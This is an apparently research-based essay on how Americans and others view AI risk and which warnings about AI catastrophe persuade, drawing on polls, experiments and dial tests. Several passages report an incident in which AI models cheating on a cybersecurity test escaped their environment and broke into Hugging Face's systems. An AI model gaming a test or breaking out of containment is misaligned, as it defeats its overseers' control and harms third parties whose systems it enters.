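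By 2026 Republicans were hearing different things about AI from their own leaders. Trump wanted fewer rules and faster development. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, opposed Trump's efforts to override state AI laws, and the White House fought a Republican AI safety bill in Utah.

In May 2026, Politico's *Poll* found the same division among voters. People who had voted for Trump in 2024 split evenly, 42% to 42%, on whether AI's benefits outweighed its risks. Only 13% wanted the government to leave AI to the market, while about three-quarters wanted either strict rules or broad principles that companies would work out for themselves. Those two options are very different, so the combined figure doesn't show majority support for strict regulation.

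The poll also separated Trump voters who identified with his MAGA ("Make America Great Again") movement from those who did not. Among non-MAGA Trump voters, 54% put safe and well-regulated AI first, even if China developed AI faster. MAGA voters split evenly, with 42% favoring that position and 42% favoring developing AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. They were also less likely than other Trump voters to expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates (42% against 51%), and more likely to think the administration had done enough to make the country the world leader in AI (55% against 43%).

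The voters most attached to Trump were closest to his position, as we would expect if they followed party cues. We would also see this pattern if people who already shared his optimism about technology were more likely to join the MAGA movement. Any influence from party cues had limits, since as many MAGA voters rejected the race with China as accepted it.

Republican candidates may therefore lose votes by following the president. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that Trump voters in Republican states prefer candidates who would regulate AI companies and make them liable for harm, and would oppose Republicans who push to accelerate AI. However, the institute campaigns for such policies. Voters also seldom choose a candidate on one issue, and few of them rank AI among their top concerns.

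### Is the pattern American?

The best comparison across countries did not find the divide that should appear if left and right naturally saw different dangers in AI. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Neither political ideology nor trust in government predicted whether people agreed that AI requires regulation, but people who thought AI was risky were more likely to agree.

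Lundgren and Tallberg also showed respondents pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. Respondents chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than ones that put innovation first, and the preference was similar on the left and right. But they estimated the effect of ideology on support for regulation across all seven countries together. Americans made up a seventh of the sample, so a moderate divide among Americans could disappear in the average. Lundgren and Tallberg also asked about regulation, on which American parties differ little, rather than about catastrophe or whom people trust.

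Party differences do appear in Germany on the narrower question of AI moderation. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), supporters of the German Greens and of the American Democrats were more likely than supporters of other parties to favour all four kinds of moderation in the survey, including moderation for safety and to reduce bias. The study attributes this pattern to signals from party leaders, whose rhetoric matches it. But people who care about bias may have chosen the Greens or the Democrats for that reason.

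*Will AI Take My Job?* (2025) used Latin American surveys from 2017 to 2023 and found that education and political orientation most consistently predicted fear of losing work to AI. A latent class analysis also identified a group of "Disillusioned Pessimists", who distrusted institutions, expected the economy to do badly and feared AI the most. So politics affects fear of AI outside the United States too, although a general distrust of institutions can raise that fear without any party's encouragement.

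Elsewhere, the clearer division is between the public and the people who govern it. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians tended to think AI would complement workers, while the constituents tended to think it would replace them. In Britain, *UK Compass*, based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 adults, reports that the public wants more active regulation and that views are broadly consistent across demographic groups. Diane, a former teacher in Lancashire, said of AI, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us." She didn't say whether she meant politicians or companies, and no published survey in Britain appears to have asked each party's supporters which of the two they fear.

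## Which warnings persuade, and whom

Tests of warnings about AI catastrophe seem to conflict on whether emphasizing existential risk works. In experiments with 10,800 people, headlines about existential threats made readers think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. In a test where 1,063 people judged which messages would get them to act, existential risk came last of six themes. These results can both be right, because the experiments measured what people believed about AI, not what they thought would get them to act.

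### Does extinction crowd out everything else?

Some critics argue that extinction warnings distract from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography, and that this suits the companies responsible. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about distraction in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons through Prolific, in samples balanced by ideology and gender.

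One group of participants read five headlines with short opening texts about existential threats from AI, another read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

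The existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. That is about the rise we would see if one reader in four moved up one step. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rating rose by 0.31, but that rise was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of them would look significant by chance even if no headline had any effect.

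The experiments showed no consistent sign that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the first, people who read the existential headlines thought AI slightly more capable of causing immediate harms (0.18 points). The best evidence for the critics comes from the second, in which similar headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of ten, though this just missed significance after correction. The third, larger experiment showed a small, non-significant increase. With or without the headlines, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

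This is good evidence that the two worries don't compete in a reader's mind, at least for a few minutes. It doesn't fully answer the critics, though. People can rate every danger as serious, but newspapers have limited front-page space and legislative committees can hold only so many hearings. Extinction could crowd out discrimination in both places even if readers cared just as much about discrimination as before. The experiments also measured belief more than fear, and someone can believe that AI is capable of destroying humanity without being afraid that it will.

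### An evening at Harvard

A longer, more personal warning can change people's estimates more if they haven't heard the arguments before. In March 2026, about 180 people at Harvard heard Nate Soares, an author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, speak for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end. Kestin and Soares gave the audience the same short survey before and after, and matched the two sets of answers for 89 people.

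Estimates of the risk rose modestly over the evening. The average went from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times. The median went from 50% to 70%, but people were choosing from seven ranges, so it moved up by only one range. Most of the change came from people who knew less about the subject.

| Had heard or read about the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
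|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers started with about the same estimates as everyone else, so their larger increase wasn't due to having more room to rise. They also became more confident in their answers. The most likely reason their estimates rose more is that the arguments were new to them, while people who had read a great deal had already taken those arguments into account. The fall among experts is based on the answers of two people, who may have found Kestin's counterarguments more persuasive than Soares's case.

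The audience and the study's design limit what we can conclude. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 respondents already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterwards. Newcomers who spend an evening at a lecture on human extinction are unusually willing to listen. The study had no comparison group, Soares helped write it, and people who have just heard an hour of argument may feel they ought to have changed their views. Kestin and Soares kept the survey anonymous, which reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it.

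Asking people directly whether a warning changed their views produces even larger effects, but less reliable ones. In a pilot described in Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach*, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. But participants tend to say, out of politeness, that alarming material has alarmed them. Hoes and Gilardi avoided this problem by comparing separate groups, and found an effect of a quarter of a point.

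### What would make someone sign a petition

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, and showed them to 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The respondents came from five online panels, and the researchers weighted the answers by age, gender, region, education and 2024 vote.

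The study used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. In the simplest way of scoring, a message that appears 100 times and is picked as most compelling 40 times and least compelling 15 times gets +25. The method forces people to choose between messages, which is useful because many respondents would call every message important on an ordinary scale.

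Messages about jobs did best on average, followed closely by those about children. Messages about weapons did moderately well, and those about existential risk did worst. The paper's abstract describes existential risk as the worst theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second-worst for most groups and fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about inequality did best with people aged 25 to 34, while those about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

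Respondents picked a worst message each time they picked a best one, so the scores balance around zero and some theme has to finish last. Even if all 18 messages would have made people eager to sign, the weakest would still have had a negative score. The test therefore doesn't show whether an extinction message gets more signatures than no message at all. Nobody actually signed anything either, and people are poor judges of what will persuade them.

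Each theme was also tested with only three messages. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, written in the voice of a user whose AI therapist had made them "doubt what's even real anymore". Without it, the theme's average was about zero. A better-written extinction message might likewise have raised that theme's average, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme mattered more than style.

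They offer three reasons why warnings about extinction do badly. People push away reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The researchers admit they have no direct evidence that any of this applies to AI. Their results and those of Hoes and Gilardi count somewhat against the first reason. If people rejected warnings that reminded them of death, extinction headlines should not have raised their belief in the danger, and messages about weapons of mass destruction should also have done badly.

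Personal relevance explains more about which warnings persuade. Children and jobs are part of most people's lives, and Google searches follow the same pattern. Interest in "AI extinction" stayed very low after the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and after international summits. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had confided in a chatbot.

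Putting an early date on a danger doesn't seem to make people more worried about it. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which Anil Menon and a co-author told randomly chosen groups that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those given the early date were not significantly more alarmed than those given the late one. So campaigners who warn voters about superintelligence may gain little by saying it is two years away.

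### Why the tests seem to disagree

Suppose a woman reads headlines about extinction and raises her rating of AI's capability to cause it from 3 to 4. This counts as a success for the extinction message in Hoes and Gilardi's experiment. The next day, someone shows her four messages and asks which would make her sign a petition. She picks the one about her son's chatbot and puts extinction last, which counts as a failure for the extinction message in Trippenbach and colleagues' test. Her answers are consistent because she can believe AI is capable of causing extinction and still be more willing to sign a petition about her son's chatbot.

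The studies also made different comparisons. Hoes and Gilardi compared an extinction warning with no warning, while Trippenbach and colleagues compared one with competing warnings. Both studies found that people take present harms more seriously than existential ones, which is the only point where they overlap. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the results in their article are about beliefs.

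People may also hold back from acting because nothing they can do seems likely to work, a belief that mattered a good deal in Shreedhar's study of species loss. A letter to a representative might get an age limit put on chatbots, but it looks feeble against human extinction. This is a guess, but it would explain why people who fully believe the warning don't sign.

Warnings about jobs have a similar problem. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared deeply about losing work to AI but seldom thought of it as a political matter. They felt it was up to them to retrain. This is in some tension with the survey, where jobs ranked first, and is a reason to run a test that counts letters and signatures.

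### Executives, and then an incident

The firm Engagious ran dial tests on AI warnings in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Engagious' *Dial Testing Group vs. Focus Group* explains the method. As participants listen to a script, each turns a dial between 0 and 100 to show how much they agree with or like what they are hearing. The system reads every dial once a second, and the moderator writes the group's average beside each sentence. The moderator can then ask why the score fell at a particular line. Participants don't have to recall their reactions from memory, and a loud participant can't sway the others while the script plays.

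The July script cited the heads of AI companies, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, to give people a reason to fear catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). For the August round, Engagious replaced the executives with the story of a real event. OpenAI models that were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Booth, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026).

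Most participants hadn't heard the story, and many were horrified by it. According to Engagious, the August groups no longer saw catastrophe as implausible fearmongering, and the story had a sizable persuasive effect.

Engagious gives neither the size of the groups nor the dial scores, so we can't tell whether "sizable" means five points or thirty, or whether it rests on a dozen people or a hundred. The firm also changed other parts of the script between the rounds. It acknowledged that the danger sounds like Hollywood, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising. The earlier claim had been poorly received because users didn't think AI was making *them* dumber. Any of these changes could have helped. Engagious' *We solve messaging challenges* promises clients "winning messages", so the firm also has a commercial interest in reporting that a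 rewrite worked.

Still, the finding is believable because it fits what people told Rethink Priorities in 2023, when a common reason for rejecting the extinction warning was that AI was not a threat yet. A story about something that has already happened answers that objection, unlike a famous person's prediction. The dial tests are best treated as a source of ideas for a proper experiment. Half the participants would hear the executives, half would hear about Hugging Face, and every other sentence would be the same.

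### Who should give the warning

Distrust of AI companies does not seem enough to explain why conservatives rejected the executives' warnings. Democrats trusted those companies less than Republicans did in Pew's February 2026 survey, so if distrust of the speaker were all that mattered, liberals should have been harder to convince.

One possibility is that a warning gains credibility when it goes against the speaker's interests. People who think Altman wants to sell AI may take notice when he says it could be dangerous. People do discount good news from the industry. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 2,716 people, in which 67% distrusted leaders in government and technology who said that AI would not cause widespread job losses, and 26% trusted them. A simpler explanation is that liberals were already more afraid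 of extinction, so almost any speaker would have convinced them more easily.

Some campaigners have stopped relying on authorities and now pay people whom audiences already like. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the YouTube channel of ControlAI, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a creator got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. For a decade before that, wealthy donors had mostly funded efforts to persuade elite institutions.

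These figures measure reach, not persuasion. A million people can watch a video and soon forget it, and some will trust a creator less when they learn who paid. But a message that only 8,000 people see can't do much, however good it is. None of these tests kept the warning the same and changed only the speaker. For a conservative audience, the obvious speakers to test are a retired general, a pastor, and an engineer who has left one of the AI companies.

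### What comes first, and what to ask for

Engagious recommends that speakers start with problems people already have, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy. They should then tell the Hugging Face story, go on to catastrophe, and finish with what the government should do. The idea is that people will listen to a speaker's stranger claims if the speaker is right about electricity bills.

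The firm had this order in mind before the first round, and it reports no group that heard the topics in a different order. The evidence therefore shows that people responded well to a script in this order, but not that the order was the reason. Trippenbach and colleagues offer some indirect support for the order, since it begins with jobs and children, which people find most compelling. The order has a drawback when time is short, because a listener who stops paying attention after a minute will have heard about data centres but nothing about catastrophe.

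The evidence on what to ask for is more useful. Engagious tested six measures:

- tests of AI systems for risks by the Department of Energy
- a duty on AI companies to report worrying incidents
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- tighter export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centres

In the July round, people supported these measures whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Conservatives liked them better than "more regulation", because that phrase made them think of bureaucracy, and even in August they accepted regulation only grudgingly. Liberals complained instead that companies would flout the rules or the government would enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

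A communicator can address both reactions by describing a measure and saying who would enforce it. "Companies must report it within days when an AI system gets out, and an inspector can fine them if they don't" gives conservatives a specific measure and liberals some reason to think it will happen. More importantly, people needn't believe in the risk of extinction to support a measure that would reduce it, such as incident reporting. Booth notes that state laws in California and New York require companies to disclose only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose what happened at Hugging Face.

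Some popular measures address only some of the dangers of AI. A local vote on a data centre would reassure someone worried about water and power, but it wouldn't affect what the models inside can do. A kill switch helps most with dangers that an alert human can stop in time.

### Comparing AI with nuclear war

The Center for AI Safety's statement listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The comparison quickly conveys how bad the worst case could be, and it seems to have done little to put off a general audience. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement. Only about 40% agreed in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates.

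But comparing AI with other threats invites people to rank them, as many of the statement's critics did in 2023, and AI does poorly in such rankings. Rethink Priorities reports that when YouGov asked people to choose from a list that year, more than three times as many chose nuclear war as chose AI.

Fear of nuclear war also drew on real events. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on the United States, moved the public, and Trippenbach and colleagues think this was because the danger was not really abstract. Schoolchildren had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions of adults remembered bombed cities. AI has caused no comparable disaster. The closest event campaigners can cite is the break-in at Hugging Face, and its immediate consequences were limited.

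Comparing AI to nuclear weapons may be more useful for explaining remedies than for conveying the size of the danger. Some conservative men in the dial tests feared that if the United States restrained itself, nothing would restrain China, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. People already know from nuclear weapons that rivals who distrust each other can sign treaties and let inspectors in. A speaker could make that point without claiming that AI is as dangerous as the bomb. Given how Trump voters ranked the messages, a warning about terrorists or hostile states using AI to make weapons would probably do better with the same audience than one about machines taking over. But that warning suggests that only a trusted few should control AI, which will alarm anyone who considers those few the problem.

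### Hollywood: use it or correct it?

Most people already have a picture of AI disaster from films, usually one in which machines rise up. Communicators can build on that picture or try to replace it.

The argument for building warnings on science fiction is that familiar images need less explanation. In the August dial tests, participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *I, Robot*, *Terminator*, *Maximum Overdrive*, *Mission: Impossible* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious thinks its script encouraged this by mentioning science fiction openly. The references didn't make people dismiss the warning, because the script also included a real incident.

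One argument for correcting the picture of AI rebellion is that it is easy to dismiss, since a listener need only reply that machines don't get angry. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that films leave people thinking of killer robots and heroic humans, so that an AI takeover seems like a supervillain plot rather than a policy problem. The wrong picture can also lead to the wrong remedy, as it did with radon. Someone who expects a revolt will want strong humans ready to switch the machines off, and may see no need to examine the goals of a polite and helpful system.

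Correcting an audience's picture of AI catastrophe takes time and can sound like a lecture. A speaker who opens with "forget *The Terminator*" also reminds everyone of the film, but that is probably a minor problem, since Carpenter and Young found that reminding Americans of killer-robot films had no significant effect on the public as a whole.

The two aims are easier to combine than they sound, because several of the films that participants named aren't really about hatred. The ship's computer in *2001* kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it. In the film of *I, Robot*, the central computer decides that protecting humanity requires taking charge of it, much like a genie that grants a wish too literally. A speaker can therefore accept the comparison to a film but correct the motive: "You're thinking of *2001*. The models that broke into Hugging Face weren't angry with anyone. They were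 trying to get a better score on a test." This reply keeps the vivid image but removes the hatred, which lets people avoid responsibility.

That is a hunch, and the dial tests don't show whether it is right. To test it, researchers could give people a warning that uses the film, one that rejects it or one that changes the motive. They should then ask people both how worried they are and what would have prevented the disaster, because a warning has only half succeeded if it raises worry but leaves everyone asking for a bigger off switch.

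### Should campaigners lead with extinction?

The case against emphasizing extinction is mainly about getting people to act. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that three years of prominent extinction warnings produced no mass movement, and that anger over harm to children and lost jobs can lead to laws that also reduce the risk of extinction. For example, a government responding to a teenager's suicide might require companies to test models before release, submit to independent audits, accept liability and protect whistleblowers, all of which can apply to more than chatbots for teenagers.

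They acknowledge that this could go wrong. Legislators might stop at parental controls and content warnings, which would calm the public but leave dangerous models unregulated. The industry might dismiss the campaign as a moral panic. Getting from those measures to laws on dangerous models depends on someone deliberately making the connection, and the people who were already worried about catastrophe are best placed to make it.

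Supporters of leading with extinction can reply that most of the obvious remedies for job losses, such as retraining, would do nothing about an AI system that escapes control, yet a public that has heard only about jobs will be satisfied with retraining. They can also argue for candour. If campaigners care most about extinction but talk about children because children test well, an opponent will eventually point this out, and the campaigners will lose trust they need. The results from Harvard suggest that the arguments can shift the views of newcomers who spend an hour on them. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, warning about extinction didn't consistently make readers care less about present harms, which removes one of the best reasons for silence. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that public debate "shouldn't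 be 'either-or'".

The ranking of themes may be out of date as well, because Trippenbach and colleagues ran their test nine months before the Hugging Face incident and almost a year before the industry's warnings of September 2026. If a real example makes catastrophe believable, an extinction message that includes one might no longer rank last, so researchers should repeat the test.

Current evidence favours opening a petition or mass campaign with a concern that affects people directly. There is much less reason to delay mentioning extinction to an audience that has agreed to listen, such as a lecture hall, a legislator's office or the viewers of a long video. In either case, the speaker has to raise the catastrophe at some point, and a real incident seems the best way to introduce it.

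A warning that people associate with Democrats may lose Republicans whatever it says, even if it leads with jobs. Blue Rose Research pooled experiments on more than 1,000 short political videos and found that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. Its sample script accuses "mega-corporations" of planning to fire everyone, promises new jobs at the expense of billionaires, and includes the lines "They work for the bots. We work for you." To a Republican viewer, this is an attack ad. The experiments measured support for a party, so they don't show whether Republican viewers became less worried about AI, but a party with such an effective message will be tempted to use it until people associate the subject with that party.

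The survey questions behind such campaigns can push in the same direction. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank that favours technological innovation, objects that Blue Rose made people choose between helping workers and letting technology companies profit, when they might want both. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to a poll that makes people choose between safety and beating China.

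The extinction theme can also become partisan, because fear of extinction rose among liberals after 2023 but not among conservatives, and Trump has called AI's risks a hoax. The children theme may be the most politically neutral. Trippenbach and colleagues regard it as a concern of both parties, and its three messages varied least in how well they performed.

Majorities in both parties told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI, so there is still bipartisan agreement that could be lost. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, arguments not attributed to a party also brought optimists and pessimists closer together. Real politicians have parties, so their nearest equivalent is a joint warning from a Democrat and a Republican, like Warren and Hawley's letter on data centres, but none of these tests included one.
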